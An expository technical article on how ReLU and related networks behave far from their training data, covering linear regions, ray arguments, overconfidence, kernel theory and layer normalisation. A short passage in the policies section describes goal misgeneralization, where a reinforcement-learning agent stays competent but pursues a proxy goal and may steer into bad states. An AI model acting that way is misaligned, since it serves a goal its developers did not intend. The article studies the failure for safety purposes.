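# What the Geometry of Piecewise-Linear Networks Predicts about Behaviour Far from the Training Data

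## What is a piecewise-linear network, and what counts as far from its training data?

A piecewise-linear network is a neural network whose output, drawn as a graph over its inputs, consists of finitely many flat pieces joined at their edges. Such networks are usually built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) note in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that networks of this type are among the most common in machine learning. Because there are finitely many pieces, a straight path away from the training data eventually crosses its last edge, after which the output rises or falls at a constant rate indefinitely. The question is whether this yields principled predictions about how a learned system misbehaves when its inputs change.

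The question matters most for systems that act. A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, and in deep reinforcement learning (training by reward) that rule is a neural network. Developers often train it under one set of conditions and use it under another. For instance, in *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained policies to hold buses at stops on a simulated twelve-line system with normal passenger demand, then ran them with up to fifty times that demand. With a theory of what the network computes far from its training data, an engineer could predict what sort of misbehaviour would occur.

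### Units, patterns and regions

A unit multiplies each number in its input x by a weight, sums the results, and adds a number called the bias. It then applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its output is max(0, w·x + b). The unit is active when this output is positive. Units form layers, each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its input, and the last layer omits the ReLU. In the simplest case, training changes only the weights and biases.

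For any given input, some units are active and the rest output zero. The activation pattern records which units are active. As long as the pattern stays fixed, each active unit outputs its sum unchanged and each inactive unit contributes nothing, so the whole network, however deep, computes a single formula Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. (Mathematicians call such a formula affine, but much of the machine-learning literature calls it linear.) The set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region.

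Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out V and a explicitly and describe each region as an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit. Each region is therefore convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside it. N units allow at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Convolutions, skip connections and max pooling, which are standard in image networks, keep the output piecewise linear.

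Stargalla and colleagues work through a small network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units each. Wherever x is positive and y exceeds x, the first two units of each layer are active and the third is off. The first layer outputs (x, y, 0), the second turns this into (y − x, y, 0), and the output layer subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives −x. That formula holds throughout a wedge of the plane that extends to infinity. A region that extends to infinity is called an outer region. A ray starts at one point and continues forever in a fixed direction. Every ray ends up in an outer region and stays there, and the proof needs little more than the fact that the regions are convex and finite in number.

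Definitions of a region vary in the literature, and Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent ones in common use. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call a set of inputs with the same activation pattern an activation region. They reserve "linear region" for a connected area without a kink, which need not be convex. The two differ when, for example, a whole layer switches off, though for generic weights their counts are very similar. Activation regions are convex, which makes them more convenient for studying behaviour far from the training data.

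Real networks also have far fewer regions than the possible maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions on two-dimensional planes through the input space of digit-recognition networks and found roughly N²/2 for N units, or about 1,800 for a network of 60. Training changed the count only slightly.

### Four units that imitate x squared

Take a network with one input and four hidden units:

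f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x) + 2 ReLU(−x − 1)

At the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the network outputs 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which are exactly the values of x². Its slope changes at three breakpoints, −1, 0 and 1, which divide the input line into four regions.

| Inputs | Active units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x below −1 | ReLU(−x), ReLU(−x − 1) | −3x − 2 |
| −1 to 0 | ReLU(−x) | −x |
| 0 to 1 | ReLU(x) | x |
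| x above 1 | ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) | 3x − 2 |

Between −2 and 2 the network approximates the square fairly well, with an error of at most a quarter. At 1.5, for example, it gives 2.5 where the square is 2.25. Outside that range its output is increasingly too low. It gives 7 instead of 9 at x = 3, 28 instead of 100 at x = 10, and 298 instead of 10,000 at x = 100. The shortfall beyond 1 is exactly (x − 1)(x − 2), so it grows with the square of the distance. The right-hand outer region starts at 1, well inside the data. The data points at 1 and 2 fix its slope at 3, and no later breakpoint changes it.

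Whether 298 is a mistake depends on which function the five points were sampled from, since they fit x² and f equally well. More generally, *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that for any finite window of training data, infinitely many processes agree inside the window to any chosen tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside it. The data therefore leave the continuation open, and the form of the network determines it. Sometimes the straight continuation is correct. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ReLU network trained on |x|, over an interval that contains the corner, continues it with essentially no error.

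The weights above are hand-picked, but training produces the same kind of behaviour. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) fitted networks with 512 hidden units to several simple functions, including x². Outside the training data, the ReLU networks continued in straight lines, while networks built from tanh, a bounded S-shaped function, levelled off at a constant. Rocha and colleagues trained 64-unit networks on x² between −3 and 3. A ReLU network that matches the parabola's slope of about 6 at the right edge of this range continues roughly as 6x − 9.

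They also tried GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The trained network grew in both directions, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, while the correct square is 40,000. A GELU network approaches a straight line without ever becoming one, so a network doesn't have to be strictly piecewise linear to make this kind of error.

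More training data inside the range reduces the error there, but the network is still a straight line past its last breakpoint. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve hidden units on between 5 and 150 points. The error inside the range fell about eightfold as they added points, mostly because training placed the breakpoints better.

### Policies and the ways they fail

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) follows the usual notation, in which a policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Many agents also learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and favour actions with high estimates. In deep reinforcement learning, both are neural networks. A Q-function built from ReLUs with a linear output can rise without limit along a ray,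 even when the reward it is meant to estimate is bounded.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and the inputs it receives in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives everyday examples: a medical model is moved to another hospital, or a vision system is used with a new camera in a new climate. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) singles out covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. Asking the four-unit network for the square of 100 is a pure example of covariate shift.

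Being far from the training data is harder to define in reinforcement learning, because an agent's choices help determine what it encounters next. A learned policy can choose actions that its dataset barely covers even when the environment hasn't changed. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list this among several incompatible uses of the term "distributional shift". They also warn that robustness to one change, such as altered visuals, is no evidence of robustness to another, such as altered physics.

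A policy can fail in very different ways after a shift. Suppose a newcomer to a city has learned to reach the station by following the morning crowd. In thick fog, the newcomer gets lost. This is a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything competently. On the day of a big match, the newcomer follows the crowd, crosses every road safely and arrives at the stadium. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Follow the crowd" was a proxy goal because it earned the same reward as "get to the station" during training but no longer matched it after the shift.

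*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must still have the abilities the intended goal requires. Otherwise, the paper classifies the case as a failure of capability.

The difference between incompetence and pursuing the wrong goal matters for both safety and remedies. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one risks only accidents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that if an agent plans with a learned model of its surroundings, improving that model should make the agent more competent, but if its learned reward is skewed, the better model may also make it more effective at reaching the wrong goal.

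### Large, unfamiliar or recombined

"Off-distribution" can mean that inputs are very large, that they are unfamiliar but of ordinary size, or that they combine familiar features in a new way. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that training could have produced. That definition covers all three cases, but the geometric theorems about rays cover only large inputs. They describe what happens beyond some distance but do not show that any actual input lies that far out.

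Large inputs are those like x = 100 in the worked example. Zhang and colleagues study a similar case in their bus system, which they call magnitude extrapolation, but they note that a demand multiplier is not itself a distance in input space. Having fifty times as many passengers changes which situations the policy encounters, but does not necessarily multiply every number in its input by fifty.

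An input's size may also be lost inside the network. Many modern networks use layer normalisation, which *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, for each input separately, the operation subtracts the mean of a layer's values, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each value. The values (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before the learned scale and offset. Because the standard deviation depends on the input, dividing by it is not a linear operation. A network with layer normalisation is therefore not strictly piecewise linear, and the theorems for plain ReLU networks do not carry over unchanged.

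An input can be unfamiliar without being large. Image networks commonly receive pixel values between 0 and 1, so every 32-by-32 colour image, whatever it depicts, lies within about 55 of an all-black one (the square root of 3,072, the number of values in the image). Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. An unfamiliar input can even be smaller than the familiar ones, as in Kirk and colleagues' example of a policy that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 and then encounters friction of 0.2. Unfamiliar inputs that are not large may still lie in an outer region, but this is not guaranteed. It is possible because outer regions can begin inside the data, as one does in the x² example.

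A combination can be new even when each value in it appeared in training. Kirk and colleagues let friction vary in training while gravity stays at 1, and let gravity vary while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 then combines values that appeared in training, but never together. Similarly, Xu and colleagues mention image collections in which camels appear only in deserts.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measured new features and changed correlations in common image benchmarks and found that one or the other dominated most of them. Most training methods designed for distribution shift beat ordinary training on at most one of these two groups of benchmarks. In the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues moved a coin away from its usual place at the end of a video-game level. This change also rearranges familiar things and involves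 no large inputs.

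## What can be proved about such a network far from its data?

A network has finitely many activation regions, and each is convex, so its output along any ray eventually becomes a straight line.

### Every ray ends in one region

Start at a point p and move in a direction u, so that after a distance t the input is p + tu. The ray cannot leave a convex region and come back, because if two points of the ray lie in the region, so does everything between them. Each region therefore covers one unbroken stretch of the ray, or none of it. Together, finitely many such stretches cover the whole ray. If every stretch had an end, one of those ends would be the farthest, and the ray beyond it would belong to no region. So one stretch has no end. From the distance t₀ at which it starts, a single formula Vx + a holds, and the output is

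f(p + tu) = V(p + tu) + a = t·Vu + (Vp + a)

This is a slope, Vu, times the distance, plus a constant. Hein and colleagues prove the same lemma by contradiction for rays from the origin. A ray that kept crossing between regions forever would have to return to one it had left, which is impossible because the regions are convex.

A linear region, as Hanin and Rolnick define it, need not be convex, so a ray can leave one and re-enter it. The conclusion still holds for these regions because each is a union of activation regions, apart from its boundaries.

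The number of kinks along a ray also has a limit. A straight line crosses the boundary of each first-layer unit at most once, so n units cut it into at most n + 1 pieces. Within each piece, the input to every second-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so that unit switches on or off at most once. Two hidden layers of three units each therefore allow at most 4 × 4 = 16 pieces. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, use this kind of count to show that any two regions can be joined by a path that crosses at most (m + 1)^ℓ boundaries, where m is the width of the widest layer and ℓ the number of hidden layers. This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Neither bound limits how far out the kinks lie.

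### The weights alone set the slope

Reading the slope from V requires finding the outer region first, but a scaling argument avoids that search. Let f(x; W, b) be the output of a network with weights W and biases b. For any positive t, ReLU(tz) = t·ReLU(z), because multiplying z by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

Now feed the network tx instead of x. The first layer computes W₁(tx) + b₁, which equals t(W₁x + b₁/t), and the ReLU lets the factor t through. The second layer receives t times some vector h and computes W₂(th) + b₂ = t(W₂h + b₂/t). The factor passes through every later layer in the same way, so

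f(tx; W, b) = t · f(x; W, b/t)

Making the input t times larger has the same effect as making every bias t times smaller and multiplying the result by t. As t grows, the biases on the right-hand side shrink to zero. The output varies continuously with the biases, so

f(tx; W, b) / t → f(x; W, 0)

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) use this limit in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* to show that the maximum slope of a network with biases is at least as large as that of the same network without them. They credit this observation to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

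On a ray from the origin in direction u, the output past the last kink is st + c, which divided by t tends to s as t grows. The slope s is therefore f(u; W, 0), the output of the bias-free network at u. Starting the ray at a different point p can change the constant but not the slope, because the outputs at p + tu and tu differ by at most the network's steepest slope times the length of p, and this difference divided by t tends to zero.

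In the four-unit network that approximates x², two biases are 0 and two are −1. Without the biases, the network computes 3·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x), or 3|x|, which gives the slope of 3 found earlier. The identity also gives the output for an input of 10, using x = 1 and t = 10. The biases of −1 become −0.1, the output is 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and multiplying by 10 gives 28. Because the output is 3t − 2, the ratio f(t)/t is 3 − 2/t, which is 2.8 at 10, 2.98 at 100 and 2.998 at 1,000.

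Rocha and colleagues computed the equivalent sum for their trained 64-unit GELU network, whose units behave like ReLUs far from zero. Far to the right, the 34 hidden units with positive input weights are active, and the products of their input and output weights add up to a slope of 5.50. The other 30 units are active far to the left, where the slope is −5.93. Both figures match the slopes measured at x = 200 and x = −200.

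The bias-free network also shows the approximate shape of the outer regions. When every bias is zero, multiplying an input by a positive number never changes which units are active, so each region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Hanin and Rolnick plotted the regions of a network with very small initial biases and saw approximate cones except near the origin. The biases grow during training, and so does the radius within which bounded regions occur.

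### Why confidence tends to 1

A classifier outputs one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into confidences by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes and a gap of g between their scores, the higher-scoring class gets a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−g). A gap of 5 gives 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

Along a ray, every class score eventually becomes a linear function of distance. If one class has the largest slope, its lead over each other class eventually grows linearly with distance, and the total probability assigned to the other classes shrinks exponentially.

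Hein and colleagues state the general result in Theorem 3.1. Suppose no two rows of the matrix V are identical in any linear region. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that the network's confidence in k at αx is at least 1 − ε. This confidence tends to 1 as α grows. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units. "Almost every" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope, which have zero volume. In any other direction, the slope formula implies that the network becomes confident in the class with the highest score in the bias-free network.

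Each row of V holds the slopes of one class's score. If two rows were identical, those two scores would differ by a constant, and if they were the two highest scores, confidence would level off below 1. Hein and colleagues call the condition that no two rows are identical very weak, and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it unless its output is constant.

Taken literally, the condition fails more often than that. If the first hidden layer has no more units than the network has inputs, and its weight vectors are linearly independent, then some directions switch the whole layer off. In a plain layered network, V is zero there, so all its rows are identical. But such directions are rare. For 20 units with random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, a given direction has a 2^−20 chance, about one in a million, of switching them all off. The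 theorem's conclusion fails only for inputs in the regions where the layer is off, so the exception matters little in practice.

Hein and colleagues tested the prediction by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident in some class. They always reached that level. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs. Training the networks to have low confidence on noise raised most of these factors but did not remove the effect.

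Temperature rescaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every score by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, a gap of 10 counts as 5, and confidence drops from 0.99995 to 0.993. But the halved gap still grows without limit, so going about twice as far restores the old confidence. A reject option lets a classifier abstain when its confidence is low, so it fails here, where confidence is high.

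Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques working on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs. This holds for any technique that uses only the confidences, but a monitor could check the raw scores, because a score with a nonzero slope along a ray eventually leaves the range it had on the training data. Changing the architecture can also avoid the problem. In radial basis networks, the units' outputs fade with distance from stored examples, so confidence far away approaches an even split between the classes.

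### Outer regions can contain the training data

Outer regions can start inside the data, as in the x² example, and they can make up a large share of all regions. Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of points and then enumerated every region. The table shows what share were outer regions.

| Hidden layers | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
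| One layer of 8 units | 43% | 62% | 79% | 90% |
| One layer of 16 units | 23% | 35% | 46% | 56% |
| Three layers of 16 units | 8% | 11% | 15% | 18% |

If the weights and biases are in general position, a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of N units has C(N − 1, d) bounded regions, where C is the binomial coefficient. This number is zero unless there are more units than inputs, and beyond that point it grows with each added unit.

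In deep networks, too, every region can extend to infinity. Gaines and Bi note in one of their proofs that this happens when the first hidden layer has fewer units than the network has inputs, because the input can then move in some directions without changing any unit's value, and so without crossing a boundary. Some of the digit-recognition networks in which Hanin and Rolnick counted regions have 784 inputs and 20 units in the first layer, so every possible image, including those in the training data, lies in an outer region. Two-dimensional pictures of the regions may not show this, because a plane can cut a finite piece out of an infinite region.

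Gaines and Bi also located 10,000 training points among the regions of three networks trained on real data. In two image classifiers, regions that contained data were more likely than regions in general to be outer regions. In a network that predicts house prices, they were less likely to be. They suggest that a classifier concentrates its boundaries between the classes and leaves much of the data outside them, whereas a regression network needs its boundaries where the data are. The evidence is limited because they analysed the image classifiers over 5 and 10 internal features rather than over pixels, and stopped the search after eight million regions for two of the three networks.

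### What the theorems leave open

The ray argument shows that the final straight stretch exists but not where it begins. For untrained networks with random weights, Dirksen and colleagues give a distance beyond which the slopes of the full network and its bias-free version nearly agree with high probability. The distance contains a factor of 3^L for L hidden layers, which is about 59,000 for ten layers. It suffices for the proof, but the agreement may begin at a much shorter distance.

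The slope can have any size, including zero. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for example, rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Trained networks can level off too. Rocha and colleagues fitted 15 GELU networks of various widths to x², and 14 grew without limit in both directions. In the other, every input weight ended up positive, so all the units approached zero far to the left, leaving only the output bias.

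A straight line may also be the right answer. Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for correct extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the true function, and the data must reveal all of the function's corners. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but one trained on only three teeth will not produce the other forty-seven. High confidence can also be correct. A classifier that learns whether a number is positive should be almost certain that a million is.

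The theorems also cover only one direction at a time. An input that spirals outwards can cross the same outer regions repeatedly, and the network's output may never become linear along that path.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely and remain valid. Hein and colleagues measured confidence on noise images within the valid range. For ordinarily trained networks, the average confidence in the top class was 0.46 for the digit network and 0.83 for one of the photograph networks, compared with 0.99 and 0.95 on real test images. When they searched near each noise image for the most confidently classified variant, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, the average rose to 1.00 for both networks. They also clipped their scaled-up noise images back into the valid range, and at least 98.7% still received a confidence above 95%. Networks can therefore be overconfident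 on valid images too, and a theorem about what happens at infinity cannot explain this.

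## How soon does the linear behaviour start, and what sets its slope?

Training sets the weights, which determine both the slope of the final straight stretch and the distance at which it begins. For very wide networks, theory lets us calculate both directly from the training examples.

### How training on one input changes the output on another

Suppose a network f takes one training step of size η to reduce its squared error on an input x′ with label y′. The step changes the weights by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′), where ∇f(x′) lists how strongly the output at x′ responds to each weight. The output at any other input x then changes by approximately

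−η (f(x′) − y′) · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. K(x, x′) measures how much training on x′ changes the output at x, and a value of zero means no change.

In an ordinary network, K drifts as the weights change. Xu and colleagues remove this complication by assuming the "NTK regime", in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimal steps. Each weight then moves so little that K keeps its initial value. If the output starts at zero and training fits all n examples exactly, the result is

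f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

where the α's are whatever numbers make f match the labels.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, K depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle φ between them. Up to a constant factor,

K(x, x′) = |x| |x′| · (2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ) / 2π

For two inputs of length 1, this is 1 when they point the same way, 0.16 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. Opposite inputs don't affect each other because no unit is active for both. Xu and colleagues include biases by appending a constant 1 to every input, which turns each bias into one more weight.

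### The slope is a sum over the training examples

Take an input at distance t in direction v. With the constant appended it becomes (tv, 1), which is t times (v, 1/t). Since K grows in proportion to the length of each input, the factor t comes out of every term, and the slope approaches

β = α₁K((v, 0), (x₁, 1)) + … + αₙK((v, 0), (xₙ, 1))

This is the bias-free network's output again, written in terms of the training data. Each training example can contribute to the slope in every direction, by an amount that depends on its angle to that direction.

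Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues also bounds how quickly the slope converges. In the NTK regime, the average slope between tv and (t + h)v comes within ε of its limit β once t exceeds some constant divided by ε. Making ε ten times smaller therefore requires increasing t by at most about a factor of ten. The constant depends on the training data and the direction, so the theorem alone does not give a specific distance.

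The proof uses the angle between (tv, 1) and the limiting direction (v, 0), which shrinks as t grows. A unit can still switch on or off further along the ray only if its boundary separates these two vectors. The angle is arctan(1/t), and with random initial weights the share of units that have yet to switch is this angle divided by π. That is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. Distance is measured relative to the appended constant, so the share of units yet to switch at the edge of the data depends on the scale of the inputs. If all the data lie within 0.1 of the origin, that share is about 47%.

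None of this follows from the finite number of linear regions, because an infinitely wide network can have infinitely many. The NTK result also depends on how the network learns. According to Rocha and colleagues, the kernel describes what gradient descent converges to, while the geometry of the regions describes what the architecture can represent.

For the five points used earlier for x², at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, solving for the α's with biases included gives a final slope of 2.14 on the right. The average slope between x = 2 and x = 3 is already 2.16, so the output is almost straight as soon as the data end. The kernel solution has a kink at each training point, and at x = 2 its slope drops from about 3 inside the data to about 2.2 outside.

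### What happened in trained networks

Xu and colleagues tested finite networks, with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, on more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and training settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they recorded the output at steps of a tenth of the data's radius, from the edge of the training data to ten radii beyond it, and fitted a straight line to the results. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. According to the main text, R² was "always" above 0.99, but according to the appendix, it was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases.

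The threshold is strict enough to rule out a parabola centred on the origin, which would score about 0.96 over the same stretch, and a square root, which would score about 0.98. But it can miss a bend close to the data. A function whose slope halves one radius beyond the edge would still score 0.997. The experiment therefore supports linear behaviour starting within roughly one radius of the data, but not at the very edge.

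This prevents the networks from extrapolating most curved targets. They failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, even with 20,000 training examples and at most eight input variables. They extrapolated the sum of absolute values, |x₁| + |x₂| + …, which is linear along every ray from the origin, but only with suitable training settings. They extrapolated linear targets across many settings.

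A network can still do well on a nonlinear task far from its training data if the designer builds the nonlinear step into the architecture. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest paths in a road network by repeatedly updating the distance to each junction. It adds each neighbouring junction's distance to the length of the connecting road, then takes the smallest sum. Xu and colleagues built the minimum into a graph network, so its learned parts only had to add two numbers. Trained on graphs with 20 to 40 nodes, it predicted well on graphs with 50 to 70, including some with longer edges than any in training. Versions that summed over neighbours instead did much worse. The researchers also improved predictions of the motion of stars with unfamiliar masses or distances by supplying the inverse-square term of gravity as an input.

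### Linear targets need data in every direction

A network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the target is linear. For example, suppose a network with one input and no biases is trained in the NTK regime on y = 2x, using only the point x = 1. It learns 2x for positive inputs but outputs 0 for negative ones, because the kernel K is zero between inputs of opposite sign. If the point x = −1 with label −2 is added to the training data, the network learns 2x for negative inputs too.

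The same repair works with more inputs. From the formula for K,

K(x, x′) − K(x, −x′) = x · x′

so a pair of opposite training points with opposite labels contributes an exactly linear function. This is the idea behind Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues. If the target is linear in d inputs, and the data contain d perpendicular vectors along with their opposites, the trained network equals the target everywhere. Only 2d examples are enough. The researchers solved the kernel equations for 100 such training sets, each rotated at random, and the test error was zero to machine precision.

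Real data can't be chosen so precisely, so Theorem 2 gives a looser condition. The possible training inputs must include a connected set with a point in every direction from the origin, such as a cube or sphere around the origin. If they do, the network converges to the linear target as the number of training examples grows, however far away the test point is.

To test the condition, Xu and colleagues trained finite networks on linear targets with 1, 2 or 32 inputs. When the training data surrounded the origin, errors far outside that data were small. Errors were much larger when they fixed the first input at 0.1 in all the training data, and also when they restricted some inputs to one sign.

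With the first input fixed, no method could have learned its effect. The sign restriction is more revealing, because linear regression would still recover the target from such data. A ReLU network can represent many functions that match the target on the data but bend away from it elsewhere, so it needs data in more directions. If all 32 inputs must be positive, the data cover only one of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of signs. Uncentred pixel values between 0 and 1 have the same problem.

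Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the harm from spurious correlations, associations that hold in the training data but not in general. In their example of camels and deserts, the training data lacks some combinations of features, so the condition in Theorem 2 fails and the network may extrapolate incorrectly.

This would extend the theory from large inputs to familiar features in new combinations, but the support is thin. The researchers didn't test correlated features of this kind. Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition for success, so a network that doesn't meet it could still succeed, or could make any of many errors. The theorem also assumes a fixed kernel. "Camel" and "desert" could be directions among the features that an image network learns, though they aren't directions in pixel space, and those learned features change during ordinary training.

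### The same data allow many continuations

Infinitely many networks can pass through the same training points, and the training method selects one of them. In *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, Hanin (2021) studies the case where it selects one with the smallest weights. He considers networks with one input and one hidden layer, plus a linear term, and measures size by the sum of the squared weights of the hidden units, excluding the biases and the linear term.

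Fitting the data with the smallest weights is equivalent to fitting it with the smallest total change in slope. A bend outside the data would add to that total without improving the fit, so every network fitted this way follows the straight line through the last two data points on each side and continues along it forever. Between interior points, the fitted curve can vary, since several curves can have the same total change in slope.

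For the five points from x², this gives 3x − 2 on the right, which is what the four-unit network computed. The NTK regime gives a different line for the same data.

| Input | True square | Smallest weights | NTK regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 21.2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 298 | 214 |

The smallest-weight rule makes the continuation very sensitive to noise, because its slope depends on only two points. If the last two inputs are 0.01 apart and each label is off by up to 0.1, the slope can be off by as much as 20. Hanin leaves open whether ordinary training finds smallest-weight networks, but considers it plausible that gradient descent would do so with a weak penalty on large weights that fades during training.

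One might hope to choose between continuations by checking each against held-out data from the training range. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* shows when this can't work. Let two candidate processes differ by a root-mean-square amount ε on the training range, and let each of n labels carry random noise of standard deviation σ. Any test that uses only these data must, for at least one of the candidates, identify it correctly with probability no higher than

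Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and 100 examples, the limit is 60%, little better than a coin toss. With 10,000 examples it rises to 99%, so the obstacle is severe only when noise swamps the difference. Data from just beyond the training range can also help, because the candidates begin to separate there.

Even without noise, a network may follow none of the plausible candidates. In the same paper, the researchers trained a tanh network on sin(x) between −π and π, where a degree-9 polynomial is almost indistinguishable from the sine. Between π and 3π, the network's average error was 156% of the sine's average size, and its error measured against the polynomial was 101%. An identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x matched the first network's 0.3% error inside the training range and also had 0.3% error outside it. Those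 inputs lie on the same circle for every x, so they were never far from the training data.

### Depth, the origin and other activation functions

Theorem 1 covers only one hidden layer. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. But its kernel has no bias terms, and without biases a ReLU network's output is proportional to distance along any ray from the origin, even within the range of the training data. The result therefore doesn't show how quickly the effect of biases fades in a deep network. The four-layer networks in Xu and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence on that point.

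The output of a network that multiplies units together can grow faster than linearly. Doubling the input doubles the output of each bias-free ReLU unit, so it quadruples the product of two such units. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the NTK regime, a network with products of up to N units extrapolates as a polynomial of degree at most N. Such a network can continue a parabola beyond the training data, but its errors there can also be much larger than those of a network without products.

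A point can also be far from the training data but close to the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, moves all the training data towards infinity and finds that the network curves approximately as a quadratic near the origin. The origin is special because the boundaries of randomly initialised units cluster around it.

A single training point far to the left shows the effect. Near the origin, the kernel solution is proportional to

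1/(2π) − x/2 + (x/π) · arctan x

The slope of this expression is −0.99 at x = −3 and −0.01 at x = 3. To the right of the data, the output follows one straight line for a long way, bends near the origin, and then levels off. An output that is straight just outside the data can therefore still bend farther out. Centring the inputs usually avoids this case by putting the data around the origin.

Networks whose activation functions level off approach a constant instead of a sloped line. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that one-input networks built from tanh or sigmoid units do so exponentially fast as the input goes to plus or minus infinity. Even so, the output can still be far from its limit at the edge of the training data. A tanh unit is within 0.0001 of its limit once its weighted input reaches 5. With no bias, that happens at x = 5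 if the weight is 1, but at x = 500 if the weight is 0.01.

The constant that a sigmoid network's output approaches may not be close to the target's value at the edge of the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the target reaches 9 at both ends. The output levelled off near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other.

Xu and colleagues found that a network extrapolates well when its activation function resembles the target function. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target correctly if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratics correctly, but four-layer ones didn't, because squaring three times in a row can produce powers up to the eighth.

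Two units with input weights of opposite sign can reproduce the growth on both sides that Rocha and colleagues saw in their GELU networks. The sum GELU(x) + GELU(−x) equals x · erf(x/√2), where erf is the error function. This is 0.68 at x = 1, well short of |x|, but within 0.3% of |x| by x = 3.

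## Do normalised networks and transformers behave the same way?

Layer normalisation stops the linear growth. In a plain network that contains it, the output along a ray levels off at a constant that depends on the direction. Most current language models would do the same if one of their input vectors became very long, although no text can make that happen.

### Why the output levels off

Layer normalisation turns d values into a vector of length √d, however large the input was, before applying a learned scale and offset. For 128 units, that length is about 11.3. The scale and offset stretch and shift the sphere of possible outputs into an ellipsoid, as Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*. Later layers therefore receive only vectors of limited size, so with fixed weights their output is limited too. This holds only if every route from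 input to output passes through the normalisation, because a skip connection around it can restore linear growth.

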